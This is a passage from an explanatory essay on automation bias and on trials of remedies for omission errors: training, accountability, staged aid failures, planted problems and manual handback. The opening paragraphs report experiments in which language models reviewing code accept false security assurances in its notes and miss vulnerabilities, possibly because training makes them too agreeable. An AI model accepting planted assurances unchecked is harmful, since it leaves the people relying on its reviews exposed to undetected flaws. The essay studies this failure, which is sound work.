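The gain from rewording the assurances, which had looked like the better solution, was no longer statistically significant when the researchers tried it on new code. They had chosen the rewording because it did best among several options on the original code, so luck probably inflated the first result. Checking the claims separately gave a significant improvement for deepseek-chat and made no difference to its accuracy with true notes. The smaller gain for qwen-plus could be chance. Printing the cited line of code next to the claim didn't help, even when the line contradicted the claim.

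One of the eight variants came close to testing the effect of a missing warning without a false assurance. The researchers removed every assurance, true or false, and kept the list of operations and concerns. For vulnerable code with false notes, this presumably left the dangerous operation on the list with no concern beside it. The model did no better than when it saw the false assurance. The loss of the warning may therefore have done as much harm as the false assurance, although this was an exploratory result on 83 functions. A direct test would compare a scan that reports no problems with no scan at all.

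### Whether a model can make an omission error

The outcome definition works reasonably well for a model in the operator's place. A tool gives no alert, and the model misses the problem even though the code that reveals it is in the prompt. But the model can't be responsible for the outcome as a pilot is, so the people who use it remain responsible. When a model accepts a false assurance, the mistake is partly a commission error, because the model has followed a wrong statement. In Shin's experiment, the models that left out the pneumothorax were the aid, so their omissions were aid misses.

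The term is misleading if it implies human causes. A model doesn't get tired, and we don't need to assume that it feels less responsible when a tool is helping. It can still treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. By the pharmacist's arithmetic, this is reasonable unless the model gives a clean result more weight than the tool's record justifies. Liu and Gao suspect that an assurance gives the model a reason to move on to other operations. They also mention that training to agree with users could make a model too ready to accept what it reads. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

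Models would be convenient subjects for an experiment on reasonable reliance. Researchers could state in some prompts that the tool misses 1% of vulnerabilities and in others that it misses 50%, then see whether the model finds more of the unflagged ones when the stated miss rate is higher. The same model could examine the same code with and without the tool, in separate sessions with no memory carried between them. That would avoid the unequal groups that weakened the 2004 mammogram study. But a model that starts afresh each time can't show what happens when an operator grows used to a tool, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did over three and a half years with a reliable GPS.

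## Trials of remedies

A remedy for omission errors has to get people to look for a problem when nothing prompts them to. Preventing commission errors is easier, because the operator only has to question an alert or recommendation the aid has just given. Researchers have often tested the same remedy against both errors, and success against one has been poor evidence of success against the other.

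### A partner, a warning and the word "Verify"

The follow-up to the student flight experiment, in which students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not flag, tested three remedies. Skitka had 144 undergraduates fly the simulation, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the screen and also had 75 two-digit multiplications to work through, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

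Each student received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they must check every instruction. The rest learned about omission and commission errors by name and how to avoid them, which included watching the gauges even when the aid gave no prompt. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction from the aid.

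None of this had a significant effect on omission errors. Students who had learned about the two errors made fewer commission errors, however, following an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 among those who had to check every instruction. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published article, also reports that this training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

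The "Verify" prompt could hardly have worked against omission errors, because it appeared only beside an instruction and the aid gave no instruction when it missed an event. Seeing the word so often might have made students more watchful in general, but it might equally have taught them to check only when it appeared. The rule that students must check every instruction has the same flaw, since a student could follow it without ever looking at a gauge when the aid gave no instruction. A fairer test would be to remind students to check the gauges every few minutes, whatever the aid was doing.

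The null results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Students' error counts varied so much (a standard deviation of 1.81) that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a partner or a prompt only if it prevented about one of the six errors. To have the same chance of being detected, a difference between kinds of training had to be about 1.3 errors. The experiment would probably have missed a remedy that cut omission errors by a third.

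If two people who each miss 31% of events watch independently, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time. An improvement that large would almost certainly have shown up in the experiment, so the partners evidently did not watch independently, perhaps because the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic or because each left some of the watching to the other. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Uber's decision to put a second operator back in each test car may therefore have improved safety less than it seems, unless the two had clearly separate things to watch.

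Even the evidence for a benefit against commission errors may be weaker than reported. Skitka reports an *F* statistic of 12.80 for the effect of training, but the published means and standard deviations give about 3.8. The 12.80 is close to the variation between the groups before it is divided by the variation within them, so it may have been copied by mistake. With the lower figure, participants taught about the errors still did better than those given ordinary training, but their advantage over those given the rule to check every instruction could be due to chance.

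In a companion experiment, reported in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) tested professional pilots in crews of two in a NASA simulator. They found that the bias persisted in crews and that neither training about it nor prompts to verify had any effect. Skitka points out that, because no pilots flew alone, the experiment can't by itself show what a second pilot adds.

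Training reduced only commission errors among the students, who were undergraduates earning course credit. The professional pilots had no measurable benefit from their training. Some summaries of this research credit training with reducing omission errors among student pilots, which the papers don't support.

### Making people answer for their misses

Accountability has worked better, at least with students. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found lower rates of automation bias, which in their work covers both omission and commission errors, among students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people are accountable for presumably matters a good deal, since someone accountable for speed has a reason to check less.

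The pilots whom Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested in 1998 did not improve when the experimenters made them accountable, although those who already felt accountable made fewer errors. Accountability may have helped undergraduates but not pilots because the undergraduates started with almost nothing at stake, whereas the pilots already had a licence and a career to protect. If so, accountability would help most in jobs where nobody currently reviews the misses. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and the study of pilots may have been too small to detect a real effect.

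*The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* describes a test of instructions that combined accountability with engagement. Participants learned to run a simulated industrial process, and the instructions were meant to make some of them more attentive than others. After several routine faults, the aid that had helped them diagnose and manage such faults failed just as a new fault occurred, and a second failure followed soon after. The first failure significantly impaired participants' diagnosis and management of the fault. Because diagnosing a fault is a different task from noticing one, the results are more relevant to coping without an aid than to omission errors. The test also couldn't separate the effects of accountability and engagement, because the instructions changed both at once.

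Holding people accountable only for misses can lead them to raise more false alarms. A radiologist who must explain every missed cancer, but never a needless recall, can protect herself by recalling more women. She would miss fewer cancers but do more harm to healthy women. A trial of accountability therefore needs to count false alarms as well as misses, and to hold people accountable for both.

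### Letting people see the aid fail

Telling people that an aid can miss problems doesn't seem to help much. Skitka's students and the medical students who prescribed for fictional patients knew this, yet both groups missed far more problems when the aid didn't flag them. Watching the aid fail may help more. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches directly in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008).

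The participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded for not following the procedure. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, where valves could leak or block and sensors could fail. An aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could also check the system themselves, but each reading took a mouse click and disappeared after ten seconds. They had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

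During training, the researchers warned everyone that the aid might fail. For half the students, it then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it silently missed two of the ten, and the experimenter gave feedback after each practice session so that nobody overlooked the failures. In the test that followed, 14 faults occurred over 100 minutes. The aid was silent on the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis of the fourteenth. The published figures translate into these results:

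| | Warning only | Warning and two silent failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before the first nine faults | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the tenth fault (aid silent) | 8 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Missed the thirteenth fault (aid silent) | 2 of 9 | 2 of 11 |

About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups.

Of the students who received only a warning, 80% missed the first silent failure, compared with 18% of those who received training. Two students from the warning-only group seem to be missing from that comparison, but even if both had caught the fault, 67% of the group would have missed it. The groups were so small that one or two people behaving differently would change the percentages a lot. The experiment also had no group without an aid, so it can't show what share of the extra misses caused by the aid the training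 prevented.

By the thirteenth fault the groups were about equal, because the students who had received only a warning had improved. They had apparently learned from a single silent failure during the test what the others had learned in training. This fits the radar experiment, in which the aid slowed students down only at the first conflict that it missed. Learning this way on the job is risky because the first failure can cause an accident. The first GPS failure that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* experienced put the ship aground.

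It is less clear how the training worked. Students who had seen the aid fail checked the system about a third more often, which could explain the effect. But the researchers found no significant difference in checking between students who caught the first silent fault and those who missed it. With so few students, that could be chance. The training may also have changed how students interpreted odd readings more than how often they checked.

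Bahner and colleagues' result seems to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 18% of the students with experience of failures still missed each silent fault. But for a course designer, the difference between 80% and 18% matters more than whether training eliminates the error. The earlier training that failed had consisted mostly of verbal instruction.

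This result also fits the view that people's reliance on aids is reasonable. On that view, the remedy worked because it gave students a more accurate picture of the aid. The students with only a warning had seen the aid succeed ten times out of ten, and the others had seen it miss two. In the test it missed two of 14, so the students trained with failures had better reason to check.

The same reasoning suggests a problem with aids that rarely fail. If a warning system fails on only one flight in thousands, a trainer who wants pilots to see it fail has to stage the failure. Pilots may then think the system is much less reliable than it is and give it attention that other instruments need more. Or they may correctly decide that the staged failures were unrealistic and stop checking after a few months. Bahner and colleagues tested their students right after training, so their study doesn't show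 how long the benefit lasts.

Training has to include the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Afterwards, students checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more when the aid flagged nothing. People seem to judge an aid's diagnoses separately from its failure to flag anything. The mammogram readers similarly distrusted the marks but still found their absence reassuring. A course built around wrong diagnoses, which are easier to stage, could therefore fail to reduce omission errors. Conversely, training with missed faults might even strengthen the belief that the aid is right when it does give a diagnosis.

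### Deciding before the aid answers

One apparent solution is to change the order of work. If the operator searches and records a decision before seeing the aid's output, the lack of an alert can't have influenced that decision. A rule can then forbid the operator to withdraw an alarm on the grounds that the aid gave no alert, as the rule in breast screening did.

Results from the prescribing experiment give an upper limit on what this could achieve. If an aid flags 90% of dangerous prescriptions and is used as usual, the medical students' miss rates imply that about 15% of dangerous prescriptions get through. If students instead check each prescription first, as carefully as they would with no aid, and keep their findings after seeing the aid's output, their miss rate on the unflagged mistakes falls from 77.8% to 49.1%, and the overall rate falls to about 12%. The procedure catches around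 three more of every hundred dangerous prescriptions, but it requires a full check of every prescription, so a hospital that bought the aid to save time would lose that benefit.

The procedure depends on the first check being as careful as an unaided one. A student who knows that a computer will check the same list next may glance at it, record "no problems" and wait, like the mammogram readers in Alberdi and colleagues' account who hold back a borderline recall. A trial of the procedure would therefore need a separate group with no aid.

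Procedures of this sort have some experimental support as a guard against wrong advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of AI suggestions. They tested several designs that forced people to think, including one in which participants decided before they saw the suggestion. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. They also tended to like the most effective designs least, which is a practical problem because people find ways around procedures they dislike. Because the AI always made a suggestion, the experiment can't show an effect on omission errors.

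By this arithmetic, the procedure seems most worth trying in work where operators are good at finding problems unaided and a miss would do serious harm. An independent first check adds little when operators are poor at finding problems themselves.

### Planting problems

Airports face a similar difficulty, since a screener may look at X-rays of bags for years without seeing a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts the image of a gun, a knife or an explosive into the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards tells the screener that it was a test. One reason for using it is that people are bad at searching for things they rarely find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people searching without an aid missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. When an aid flags most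 problems, problems become even rarer among the cases it doesn't flag.

Planted problems can work against omission errors only if the aid doesn't flag them. If a hospital slips a dangerous prescription into the pharmacist's list and the software flags it, the test measures only whether the pharmacist heeds alerts. The hospital must either find mistakes that the software misses or suppress the alert. Suppressing an alert is awkward because the hospital must ensure that the false prescription never reaches a patient and that the switch for silencing the test alert can't silence a real one.

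Planting mistakes can give the pharmacist enough reason to search unflagged prescriptions. In the earlier example, 9,415 unflagged prescriptions contained ten mistakes, and searching each one was worth about 42p against a cost of £1. If the hospital adds 100 planted mistakes, the chance that an unflagged prescription contains a real or planted mistake rises from about 0.1% to nearly 1.2%. Searching every prescription then becomes worthwhile for the pharmacist if missing a planted mistake costs them the equivalent of about £69 in embarrassment or extra training.

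Planting mistakes persuades a sensible pharmacist to do a search that costs the hospital more than it saves. Searching 9,515 prescriptions costs £9,515 and catches eight of the ten real mistakes, which saves £4,000. Planting pays for itself only if a real miss costs more than about £1,200, or if the planted mistakes steer the search to the places where the aid is weak. Planting them among the prescriptions for newborn babies, where all the real misses were, would steer the search that way at a small fraction of the cost.

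Planted problems have other side effects. Operators may learn to recognise the fakes, for example if every planted prescription comes from the same doctor, and get better at finding only those. They may also resent the tests, or hesitate over a real emergency in case it is another test. A person who has just found a planted problem might relax too soon, as the medical students may have done after dealing with a single alert.

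Planted problems may be most useful for measuring how often pharmacists miss problems, because the hospital knows the right answers. If pharmacists miss 30 of 100 planted problems, the true miss rate for problems of that kind is probably between about 21% and 40%. The hospital can repeat the exercise after a software update. Planting the same problems for a few weeks with the aid switched off would also give the unaided miss rate, which the hospital could subtract from the aided rate to find the excess.

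### Handing the task back

Students in Parasuraman's flight simulation noticed more failures when the automated routine's reliability varied, but no hospital or airline will make its equipment less reliable to keep operators alert. A more practical idea is to give the task back to the operator from time to time.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a short period of manual control improves monitoring in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants steered and managed fuel in three half-hour sessions while an automated routine watched the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and another group did so only if they had been monitoring poorly. A control group kept the automation throughout. For the first 40 minutes, all the groups were bad at detecting the routine's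 failures. After the ten minutes of manual work, the participants who had taken over detected significantly more of them.

This is one of the few remedies with direct evidence on omission errors, because participants could see the malfunctions and the routine did not deal with them. The experiment does not show why manual work helped. It might have refreshed people's knowledge of what a malfunction looks like, restored some sense of responsibility for the engines, or just broken the monotony.

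The cost is that operators lose the aid's help while they work by hand. Skitka's figures from the first student experiment give a rough idea of how much that matters. Events arrived every 40 seconds, so ten minutes contained about 15. Leaving aside wrong instructions, students with the aid gained about 0.127 of a correct response on each event that it flagged and lost about 0.377 on each one that it missed. With an aid that misses 6% of events, the average gain per event is

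0.94 × 0.127 − 0.06 × 0.377, or about 0.097

so ten minutes without the aid costs about 1.5 correct responses. Suppose the manual period then cures omission errors completely. It saves 0.377 of a response on each event that the aid misses, and has to do so about four times to make up the loss. With misses that rare, four of them take about 43 minutes to arrive. If the cure is only half complete, it has to last nearly an hour and a half.

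The balance improves if the operator takes over when little is happening, or if the aid keeps running in the background and steps in when the operator misses something it has detected. Handing back a task also has risks. It may briefly be unclear who is in charge, and an operator who is already busy could be given extra work. Limiting the manual period to people who are monitoring badly, as the researchers did with one group, would reduce interruptions, but it requires a way to identify those people, which planted problems could provide.

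### Stating what the aid does not check

A label that reads "this system may miss problems" costs little to add, but the experiments suggest that it has almost no benefit. Inattention need not be the reason, because by the earlier arithmetic a pharmacist can fully believe the warning and still have no reason to search every unflagged prescription. A label that reads "this system does not check doses for newborn babies" is more useful, because the pharmacist then knows which prescriptions are worth searching.

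A spell-checker could carry a similar label, such as "doesn't check whether a correctly spelled word is the right one". Experimenters could easily test the idea by giving one group a general warning, another group a specific one and a third no aid. They would then count the errors each group missed inside and outside the area covered by the specific warning.

They would need to count both, because a specific label may do harm elsewhere. A pharmacist who reads that the system skips newborns may reasonably assume that it checks everyone else properly. If the manufacturer's list is incomplete, the label moves omission errors to the unlisted gaps. For an aid that applies fixed rules, the manufacturer can at least list what the rules leave out. For a program that learned from examples, such as an image reader or a language model, the weak spots may be hard to describe and can change with each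 update. People also tend not to read long lists. Wording alone may be a fragile remedy, as it was when Liu and Gao told a language model to verify a tool's assurances, although they tested false assurances rather than cases where the tool flagged nothing.

An aid can also show whether it is working. A light that stays on while the system is healthy and goes out when the power fails would have distinguished the dead take-off warning on Flight 255 from a working one that had detected no problem. But the crew would still have had to notice the light, and an operator can miss one that has gone out as easily as a gauge in the red. A regular test of the warning, with a crew member listening for the voice, is therefore the safer design.
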